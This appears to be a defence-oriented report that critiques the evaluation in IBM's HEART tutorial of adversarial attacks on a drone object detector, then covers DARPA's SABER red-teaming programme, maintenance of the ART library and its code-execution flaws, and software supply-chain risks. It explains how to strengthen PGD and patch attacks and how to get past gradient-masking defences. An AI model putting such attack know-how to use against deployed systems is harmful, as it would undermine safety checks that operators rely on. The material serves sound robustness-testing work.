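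The defence raises the mAP under attack from 0.08463 to 0.27401, and Amelia concludes that it is effective. The clean score in Part 1 is exactly 1. Taken at face value, the detector lost more than nine tenths of its performance and then regained about a fifth of the loss. On the scale DARPA used for GARD, the defence would score 0.21, below even the 0.3 DARPA wanted in the first phase.

### Why the clean score is 1

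The detector scores 1 because the tutorial tests it against its own detections. Amelia runs the detector on the five pictures and uses the detections with a confidence above 0.9 as the correct answers. She then runs the same detector on the same pictures and compares the results. A score of 1 would otherwise be extraordinary for any detector on crowded street scenes.

Any detector that gives the same output each time and makes at least one confident detection would score 1 on this test, even if it misidentified every lorry. The tutorial nevertheless treats the score as confirmation that the model is performing properly and describes the answers as the dataset's "ground truth".

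The printed results hint at a problem, because the classes in the clean run include skis, snowboards and mobile phones, which are unlikely to be visible from a drone above a street in traffic. The detector may have had only low confidence in them, but snowboards, which the tutorial attributes to the attack, also appeared without it.

The scores under attack therefore measure how much the detector's output changed, not how many real objects it found. The score would fall even if the attack corrected a mistake. With only five pictures, chance can also affect the score heavily, because mAP weights every class equally. If all eleven classes listed in the clean run had reference objects, and the umbrella class had only one, losing that umbrella would lower mAP by 0.09, more than the detector's entire score under attack.

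### Whether the defence works

The PGD attack in Part 4 of HEART's *DoD Tutorial* is much weaker than the tutorial suggests. The tutorial describes PGD as the most powerful white-box attack and says that it showed Amelia the worst case. But her code allows only one step of 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so no pixel can change by more than a third of the permitted 0.03. With a single step, PGD also loses its usual advantage over FGSM. The default in torchattacks is ten steps.

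A weak attack is enough to show that a detector is fragile. If one small step changes most of its confident answers, a stronger attack would probably change more. The tutorial's warning about the undefended detector is therefore reasonable. But relying on a weak attack undermines its conclusion about the defence, because compression that removes the traces of one small step may not remove the traces of forty steps.

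Amelia also computes the attack on the undefended detector and then tests the defended one on the resulting images. This represents an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. According to the tutorial, attacking the whole system would be ideal but isn't possible, because gradients don't pass back through the compression.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way round that obstacle in 2018. The attacker compresses the image as usual when running the model, but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. This approximation is often good enough because a compressed photograph still looks much like the original. ART can make such approximations for some wrapped models, so the obstacle probably lies in how the object-detection wrapper handles this defence. A black-box attack would also have avoided the problem.

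Another problem in the code may make the two scores impossible to compare. The variable "detections" first holds the detector's results on the clean images, which serve as the correct answers. At the end of Part 2, Amelia overwrites it with the results on the attacked images, and Part 3 then uses it as the correct answers again.

If IBM's engineers ran the code in the printed order, the score of 0.27401 compares the defended detector's output with the undefended detector's mistakes under attack. A defence that restored every original detection could then score badly because it disagreed with those mistakes. If the engineers ran the cells in another order, the score could be what the text says it is. The published page doesn't show which order they used, but a tester can check by saving the clean detections under a separate name and running both evaluations again.

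### The patch

The tutorial next uses an adversarial patch, on the grounds that compression will do little to a strong pattern concentrated in one place. Amelia puts a round patch, 50 pixels across, near the top left corner of an 800-by-800-pixel picture, covering at most about 0.3 per cent of the image. She sees fewer boxes than before and concludes that the patch got past the defence.

The tutorial uses a single picture for this attack and gives no score. The patch is optimised against the undefended detector, so the attack is adaptive only in the sense that Amelia chose a patch with compression in mind. More seriously, the printed code never runs either detector on the patched picture. It draws boxes that the undefended detector produced before the patch was added, so the patch can't be the reason a box is missing.

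The attack is also meant to make the detector give a particular wrong label. The code sets that label to the variable that holds the number of pictures, which is 5, the label for "airplane". The attack therefore tries to make the detector label objects in a street as aeroplanes, apparently by mistake. The tutorial doesn't include a check for whether the detector reported any aeroplanes.

Earlier research gives good reason to expect that JPEG compression wouldn't stop a patch, but the tutorial's published code doesn't test whether it would.

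### What a sound evaluation would add

The following table sets out the scores that Amelia would need, with those that the tutorial gives.

| Images | Undefended detector | Detector with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1, by construction | Not given |
| PGD computed on the undefended detector | 0.08463 | 0.27401 |
| PGD computed on the defended detector | – | Not given |
| Patch | Not given | Not given |

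The missing score for unaltered images matters because heavy compression can make the detector miss small objects even when nobody is attacking. Most scenes a drone films contain no patches. If compression made the detector miss a tenth of the vehicles it would otherwise find, the DoD might reasonably prefer not to use compression.

A tester could repair the exercise without leaving HEART and ART:

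1. Use boxes drawn by people as the correct answers, and keep them fixed in every run.
2. Test on several hundred pictures from many places, and report how much the scores vary between scenes.
3. Fill in all the cells of the table.
4. Give PGD more steps and several random starting points until the score stops falling.
5. Attack the defended detector, both with approximated gradients and with a black-box method.
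6. Optimise the patch on one set of pictures, test it on another, and compare it with a plain grey patch of the same size.

The first step takes some work, because VisDrone's categories differ from the detector's. The fourth is easy to check and would have shown immediately that the attack was weak. If the score were still dropping after ten attack steps, Amelia would know that a one-step attack hadn't shown her the worst case.

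It would be unfair to judge a tutorial as a test report. IBM used five pictures to save computing time, and Part 4 says that JPEG compression offers no guarantee and that Amelia should tune the attack later. But JATIC exists partly because DoD testers lack experience with AI, and these testers are the people most likely to copy the code, substitute their own pictures and put the result in a report. They would learn more from a tutorial that measured a defence properly, even if it were harder to finish.

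### What a model test leaves out

Even a perfect version of Amelia's test would cover only the first of the four kinds of testing the CDAO describes. The others test whether the model works inside the complete system, whether the system can carry out its mission against a realistic enemy, and whether people can use it to make good decisions. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page offers separate written frameworks for all four, but presents JATIC as a tool for testing models.

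Sensors are one reason the results may differ. HEART's tutorial starts from ordinary colour photographs already converted to arrays of numbers. A military drone may carry a thermal camera, and its video may be compressed and sent by radio before any model processes it. A thermal camera may not detect a coloured pattern on a printed sheet if the whole sheet is the same temperature. NRTK can simulate some sensor effects, but a simulation needs checking against the real sensor.

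The public tools also lack the DoD's own images and models. A tester can install HEART on a closed network and supply classified data there, so this isn't really a fault, but readers can learn little from public scores about any drone in service. The CDAO's experience suggests that the data need as much care as the software. The office warns testers that they will "almost certainly" split data between training and testing incorrectly the first time, and should save some for later.

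A complete system can also perform better or worse than its detector, so a change in mAP doesn't show how a patch would affect a mission. If a drone tracks vehicles from one frame to the next, a patch that works in half the frames might have no effect, or one false detection might send the drone to the wrong place. A person watching the video might notice a strange pattern on a roof, or might trust the software and look only where it has drawn a box.

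### SABER

DARPA began SABER to study how adversarial attacks affect complete systems. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated such attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the risks to military systems in service therefore remain largely unknown. Outdoor experiments with patches on cars don't contradict this, because they tested a detector rather than a military system on a mission.

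In slides for prospective contractors, DARPA stated that no adequate tools existed for testing AI in this way. The slide on missing tools cites ART's documentation among its sources. DARPA had paid for part of ART, so it was also judging its own earlier work. The judgement was fair, since GARD had excluded military systems.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer managing SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". DARPA's slides mark eight places where an enemy might attack, from the scene in front of the camera to the database of training images. They list adversarial patches and hidden triggers together at one of these places. SABER's attackers can combine physical objects, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. For example, they might break into a camera to corrupt its images, or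 put a patch where a vehicle will pass.

The programme has two main exercises, each lasting nine months. In the first, an AI-controlled ground vehicle has to cross rough country while the attackers try to slow it down. In the second, the attackers try to make a small drone fail on a reconnaissance or strike mission. DARPA planned experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine of each exercise, so that the attackers could learn from each one and improve before the next.

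The score for the attacking team takes account of effort as well as damage:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three weights θ add up to 1. DARPA aimed for R to rise by 20 per cent by the third experiment and 40 per cent by the fourth.

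Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 10 metres per second slows to 4 under attack, so P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If the team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, R rises by 16 per cent to about 2.6, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. This makes sense as a measure of threat, because an attack that takes an afternoon to prepare is more worrying than one that takes a year. But anyone who wants to know how fragile the vehicle is should ask for P separately.

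For the drone exercise, DARPA's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If P used that rate, the attackers' score would fall as more missions failed. The formula works as intended only if P compares the success rate under attack with the normal success rate.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes exercises in which attackers get different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", so DARPA can learn how much an enemy would need to know. A human supervises the AI, and the attackers' success depends partly on how they affect that person's decisions. The exercises include sensors, whole systems and operators, which HEART leaves out.

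SABER funds the search for weaknesses but not the development of defences, though the attackers will tell the system's developers what they find. It excludes large language models and concentrates on the smaller models that recognise objects or steer vehicles. It also tests only two kinds of machine, chosen because they differ, in the hope that the lessons will apply to others.

The public will probably learn little from the results. SABER is a Secret-level programme, people need a clearance to attend the exercises, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

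*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. An award notice on BidPulsar lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Kitware also supplies JATIC, so its engineers are well placed to bring general lessons from SABER into public tools, if DARPA lets them.

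BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If it has kept to that plan, the ground-vehicle tests began in June 2026 and will continue until February 2027, with the drone tests to follow.

### JATIC in 2026

JATIC's position has become less certain as the office above it, the CDAO, has changed. In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense placed the CDAO under the official responsible for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO's *Organization* page doesn't mention JATIC, though it lists 2026 achievements including a chatbot service with a million users, a drone project and a network of AI agents for military planning and targeting.

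The CDAO's testing page still offered JATIC as a resource in March 2026, however, and MAITE's developers had a current version online in June. Meanwhile, the DoD's interest in testing was widening beyond image models. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a search for software that can also test AI agents.

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The DoD promised in its announcement (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026) that existing operational programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption, but it didn't name JATIC. Eleven days later, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that experts wanted the renamed office to publish as much about its work as the CDAO had.

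A programme that wants to use HEART now should ask the Super Intelligence Office whether anyone is still paid to answer questions and fix faults. It can download the code under the MIT licence either way, but a test team that depends on the MAITE wrappers will need somebody to update them when ART, MAITE or PyTorch changes.

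## Maintaining and securing the library after release

ART's MIT licence does not oblige its maintainers to provide support, so they could stop work at any time without breaking any agreement with users. But when a public library goes out of date, defenders lose more than attackers. An attacker can keep using an old copy of ART as long as one of its attacks works on the target, while a tester needs a version that works with the model currently in service and includes the attacks an enemy might now use. A release that did more good than harm at first can therefore stop doing so if the library is not maintained.

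### How long robustness tools last

Owotogbe and colleagues, who counted the attacks in 28 tools, also studied how long developers maintain such tools. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, drew 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, and searched GitHub for others. For each term, they kept up to ten of the most-starred Python repositories and up to ten code search results. This produced 334 new candidates. They inspected each one, rejected 317, including course exercises and collections of loose scripts, and added the other 17 to the original 11.

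A tool counted as active if its main branch had at least one commit (a saved change) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. Microsoft had archived the remaining one, PromptBench, which made its repository read-only. The table shows the active tools.

| Tool | First commit | Contributors | Attacks | Mean days to close an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017 | 109 | 74 | 173 |
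| SecML-Malware | 2019 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| SecML-Torch | 2023 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| LLMart | 2024 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| ASTRA-RL | 2025 | 7 | 3 | 0.04 (one issue) |

If ART's maintainers stopped work on it, SecML-Torch, which has five attacks, would be the only active alternative in the study for testing image models. LLMart and ASTRA-RL are for language models, and SecML-Malware is for malware detectors. A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is maintained. CleverHans has more stars than any other tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023.

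To estimate how long tools stay active, Owotogbe and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients' survival:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every time up to t at which a tool became inactive

Here nᵢ is the number of tools still under observation just before that time, and dᵢ is the number that then became inactive. A tool that is still active counts only up to its present age, because nobody knows when its developers will stop. Suppose one of five tools becomes inactive after a year, another is still active but only two years old, and a third becomes inactive after three years. The estimate is 4/5 after the first year and 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent, after the third.

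For the 27 tools that were not archived, the estimated share still active was 92.44 per cent after one year and 30.42 per cent after five. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months. The same paper gives lower figures elsewhere of 85.7 per cent, 25.5 per cent and 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figures probably measure time to a tool's last commit, and the higher ones time to the end of the 180-day wait. Both five-year figures are rough because so few of the tools are old.

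Commits are an imperfect measure of maintenance. Correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as repairing a broken attack, and developers may be working in another branch or a private copy. Some software also needs few changes. AutoAttack has had no commits since 2023, but researchers use it as a standard for comparison, so it should stay the same. The results also depend on the cut-off date. Six of the inactive tools had commits earlier in 2025, so counting any commit since the start of that year would have raised the number of active tools from five to 11. An "inactive" label is therefore a reason to check that a tool still works.

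### Whether GARD left a community behind

Draper hoped that a community led by IBM and Two Six would continue GARD's work after 2024, but he told the Open Source Initiative that DARPA might return if something critical was being neglected.

ART, IBM Research's library, kept its users, but development work on it shrank. It gained 837 stars in 2025, close to its best year, and in June 2026 it was still getting about 27,700 downloads a month, including automated ones. Of the pull requests (proposed changes) opened in 2021, 296 had been closed by January 2026, compared with 165 of those opened in 2023 and 60 of those opened in 2024. As of June 2026, the latest release was version 1.20.1, from July 2025.

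As of 9 June 2026, the ART repository that accompanies the paper by Nicolae and colleagues had last been changed on 12 December 2025. Unless someone changed it again within a day or two, ART then became inactive under the 180-day rule as well.

Armory's old version ended with GARD. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, Two Six last changed it in January 2024 and left 73 issues open. Its replacement had a small team and almost no outside help. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* shows 73 commits in the year to July 2025 by three people, one of whom made half. People with special access from Two Six wrote 100 of the 102 pull requests with a recorded author. The newest installable package in August 2025 had 61 downloads a month and was from June 2024, so anyone who installed Armory in the usual way missed a year of work.

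HEART continued to get new versions after 2024, but the CDAO had paid for it and for the new Armory, so one part of the DoD had taken over from another. GARD's plan worked only in part. ART gained thousands of users who needed no support from DARPA, but there is little sign that a community maintains the tools without a sponsor.

The Linux Foundation's AI and data foundation gives ART a neutral home and rules for running the project. ART reached "graduated" status there in February 2022, two years before GARD's money ran out. That status reflects a project's maturity when it graduates and doesn't come with engineers to maintain it. In February 2025, LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home*, the project's wiki, listed three contributors, none of whom had been active for almost three years. Activity seems to vary between the foundation's projects, since developers were still changing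 IBM's bias-detection toolkit in June 2026, and IBM had donated it at the same time as ART.

### How neglect misleads a tester

Maintaining these tools, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, often means keeping up with changes in other people's software, such as the interfaces of machine-learning packages. For example, HEART 0.3.3 requires a version of setuptools, a standard Python installation tool, earlier than 70. IBM added this limit because of an unresolved issue in ART and promised to remove it once ART's maintainers had dealt with the issue. The limit kept HEART working but left users with an old version of setuptools and any security flaws that later versions had fixed.

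An attack that runs but does nothing is more dangerous than a failed installation, which the tester would notice. The model's accuracy hardly changes, so the tester records the model as robust. NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0* lists a fix for a subtler error in how ART chose random positions for adversarial patches. A test with an earlier version may have tried the patch in the wrong places. In the spring of 2026, at least 8 per cent of ART downloads were of versions older than 1.19.

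An old version also lacks newer attacks. In April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, armory-library required exactly version 1.15.1 of ART. Testers using that combination didn't have the Composite Adversarial Attack that IBM Research added in version 1.17.0, or the two evasion attacks added in 1.19.0.

Updating the library can also remove tests. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that this version added support for recent YOLO detectors and dropped TensorFlow 1, along with any attacks that worked only with it. So no single release of ART supports both an old military classifier built on TensorFlow 1 and a new drone detector built on a recent YOLO model. A laboratory that tests both has to keep two installations, the older of which no longer receives fixes.

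The effect on a test result can be large. Let v be the share of models that are vulnerable and d the share of vulnerable models that the library's attacks expose. If every robust model passes, the chance that a model is vulnerable even though it passed is

v(1 − d) / [v(1 − d) + 1 − v]

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all models are vulnerable. If a current library exposes 90 per cent of them, a model that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being vulnerable. If an outdated library exposes only 40 per cent, the chance is 37.5 per cent, although the test report would show a pass in both cases.

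Testers can catch the worst failures by first running each attack on a model they know to be weak. In the test run from HEART's PGD guide, the attack left a small classifier with 46.4 per cent accuracy. If the same attack with the same settings later left it at 75 per cent, something in the software would be broken. This check wouldn't reveal attacks that the library lacks, so someone also has to compare the library with recent research.

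### Flaws in ART's own code

On 12 May 2026, official databases published three vulnerabilities in ART. All three affect versions up to 1.20.1 and are in a component for running robustness tests on Kubeflow, a system that manages machine-learning jobs on groups of computers.

NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes an unsafe way of loading models. PyTorch's usual file format can hold Python objects as well as numbers, and rebuilding those objects can run code that the file's author put there. PyTorch has a setting that restricts what a file may contain, but ART's component doesn't turn it on. An attacker who puts a malicious model where the component will load it can take over the computer. PyTorch has applied the restriction by default since version 2.6, so the flaw mainly affects laboratories with older installations.

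NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in two settings where the user names a loss function and a training method. The component runs any text it receives there as Python code, so anyone who can submit a test can run any command. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-31228*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. The third vulnerability, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* (2026), lets an attacker insert extra arguments into a command.

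The rating overstates the danger to testers who import ART's attacks into their own programs, because they don't use the Kubeflow component. The slow response is more worrying. The NIST entries point to two simple repairs: turning on the restriction and accepting only names from a fixed list. But ART's repository apparently had no changes in the first four weeks after publication, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 8 July.

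Unsafe loading matters especially in a test laboratory, because its job is to open other people's models. A military laboratory may receive them from dozens of contractors, or recover one from a captured drone. Its computers may also hold secret models and reports on how to fool them. Testers should open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that they can wipe afterwards, and ask suppliers for a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors.

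ART can also inherit flaws from the packages it uses. In 2021 its maintainers had to move to a safer version of Pillow, a common image library, as Safety's *CVE-2021-28678* (2021) records. Armory in turn inherits ART's flaws. In April 2024 the Armory package listed 25 direct dependencies and set no version limit on 17 of them.

### Attacks through the people who publish code

Attackers can insert malicious code into a library themselves rather than wait for a mistake. Underhill (2026), in *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks*, reported that they increasingly target developers' accounts and the automated systems that build and publish software. If they succeed, users receive the malicious code as an official update.

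*Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon linked a group backed by North Korea to four compromises of open-source software since 2025. *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) describes a race between attackers and defenders to find security holes in AI software. There is no public evidence of such an attack on ART, Armory or HEART.

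In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build system of Ultralytics, which publishes popular YOLO detectors, and put a cryptocurrency miner into official releases. ART now supports YOLO detectors, so a tester could easily have both packages on one computer. The miner was a nuisance that people soon noticed, but a spy could have quietly copied the tester's models or altered the test so that a weak detector passed.

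Software is easier to compromise when it depends on very few people. In August 2025 the security company Hunted Labs reported that more than 30 DoD projects used fast-glob, a file-searching package whose only maintainer was a programmer in Russia employed by the internet company Yandex. Hunted Labs found no malicious code, and a programmer's nationality is not evidence of bad intent. But when one person controls a package, an attacker can compromise it by stealing that person's password, or a government can pressure them into doing so. Armory has three active developers, so it is better protected, provided they check each other's work.

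### A maintainer's routine

At least one person other than the author should review every change. Two Six's rule that only its own staff can merge changes into Armory is a good start. Reviewers also need to check files other than source code. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust had hidden much of it in files that looked like test data. Attack libraries contain many sample images and model files that a reviewer can't read, so maintainers should generate these from a script where possible and record the source of the rest.

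Releases should come from an automated build with a signature that users can check. The Python Package Index offers Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved build system upload a package without a long-lived password that someone could steal. IBM uploaded version 0.4.4 of HEART without Trusted Publishing. The index lists a hash for each HEART file, which lets users check that their download matches the file on the index, but not that IBM made the file. A signature wouldn't have protected Ultralytics' users at first, because the attackers got in before the build system published the package. Signatures do help investigators trace where a bad release came from.

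Each release also needs a component list with the exact version and hash of every package the maintainers tested. Pinning versions protects users from new malicious updates but also preserves old flaws, so maintainers need to update the list regularly. IBM did this in HEART 0.4.4, whose release notes mention fixes to vulnerable packages on its list. A sensible compromise is to update the list monthly, wait a week before accepting any new package version, and make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

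People who find a flaw need a private way to report it. In the summer of 2025, armory-library's repository gave a general email address but had no security policy file, the usual place for reporting instructions. Maintainers could promise to reply within a week and publish a fix or a workaround within 90 days. A foundation that supports commercially used software will need a written policy when the EU's duties for open-source stewards begin in December 2027.

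New attacks create work for as long as they stay in the library. Once a module has passed the decision about release, the maintainers should accept it only with:

- a test that reproduces the published result on a known weak model
- default settings strong enough for an inexperienced tester
- a list of the package versions it works with
- a named person who will look after it

If the person who maintains an attack leaves and nobody takes over, the maintainers of the library should mark the attack as unmaintained and remove it a year later. A library with 40 working attacks is more useful than one with 74 attacks that might not work. AI agents can now do much of the routine updating of code for new versions of PyTorch, but a person still has to check that the attacks are as strong as before.

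Users need time to move before support ends. Two Six handled this fairly well. Two Six Labs' *open source strategy* announced in 2023 that the old Armory would be supported only into 2024, and the old repository's notice, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, directs users to the new one. A good notice also gives the last day for security fixes and lists the results users can no longer reproduce. Armory's new version numbers also help because they contain the date, so users can tell that "24.6.1" is from June 2024.

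### What an adopting agency should record and fund

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that organisations record the exact tool used for each robustness result, its maintenance status, and the rule they used to judge that status. The table shows an example record for an imaginary test on 2 June 2026.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | ART 1.20.1, with its commit identifier and file hash |
| Other software | PyTorch version, and a stored copy of every package |
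| Model and data | Hashes of both, and who supplied them |
| Attack | PGD: budget, step size, steps and random starts |
| Check on a weak model | Expected and measured accuracy |
| Maintenance | Last change 12 December 2025; active by the 180-day rule |
| Known flaws | Three in the Kubeflow component, which this test didn't use |
| Next review | December 2026, or earlier if a new flaw appears |

Stored copies of the packages matter most in a long military programme. If an aircraft's detector fails in 2031, investigators will want to rerun the 2026 test, but the packages may no longer be on public servers.

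The Department of Defense's *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025) already calls for similar evidence about commercial products. Under this memo, DoD offices obtain a software inventory, an incident response plan and test results or written assurances, and vendors have to document where their components come from. A free library has no vendor to supply these documents. The agency can prepare them itself or pay IBM, Two Six or another company to do so, but it shouldn't assume the Linux Foundation will.

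Maintenance is cheap compared with research. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, two would cost 6 per cent of the $10 million that the Pentagon requested for GARD's last funded year. They could keep the wrappers working, review outside contributions and rerun the attacks on weak models before each release. The contract should set a deadline for security repairs and require twelve months' notice before the work stops. It should also require general repairs to go into the public version, because a repair that only the DoD has would leave its contractors and allies exposed.

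The agency still needs a plan for when the maintainers leave. At least two of its own staff or contractors should be able to build the library from the stored copy, repair it and run the checks. They should practise this once a year on a computer without an internet connection to find any missing packages, which are easier to replace before the public project closes.
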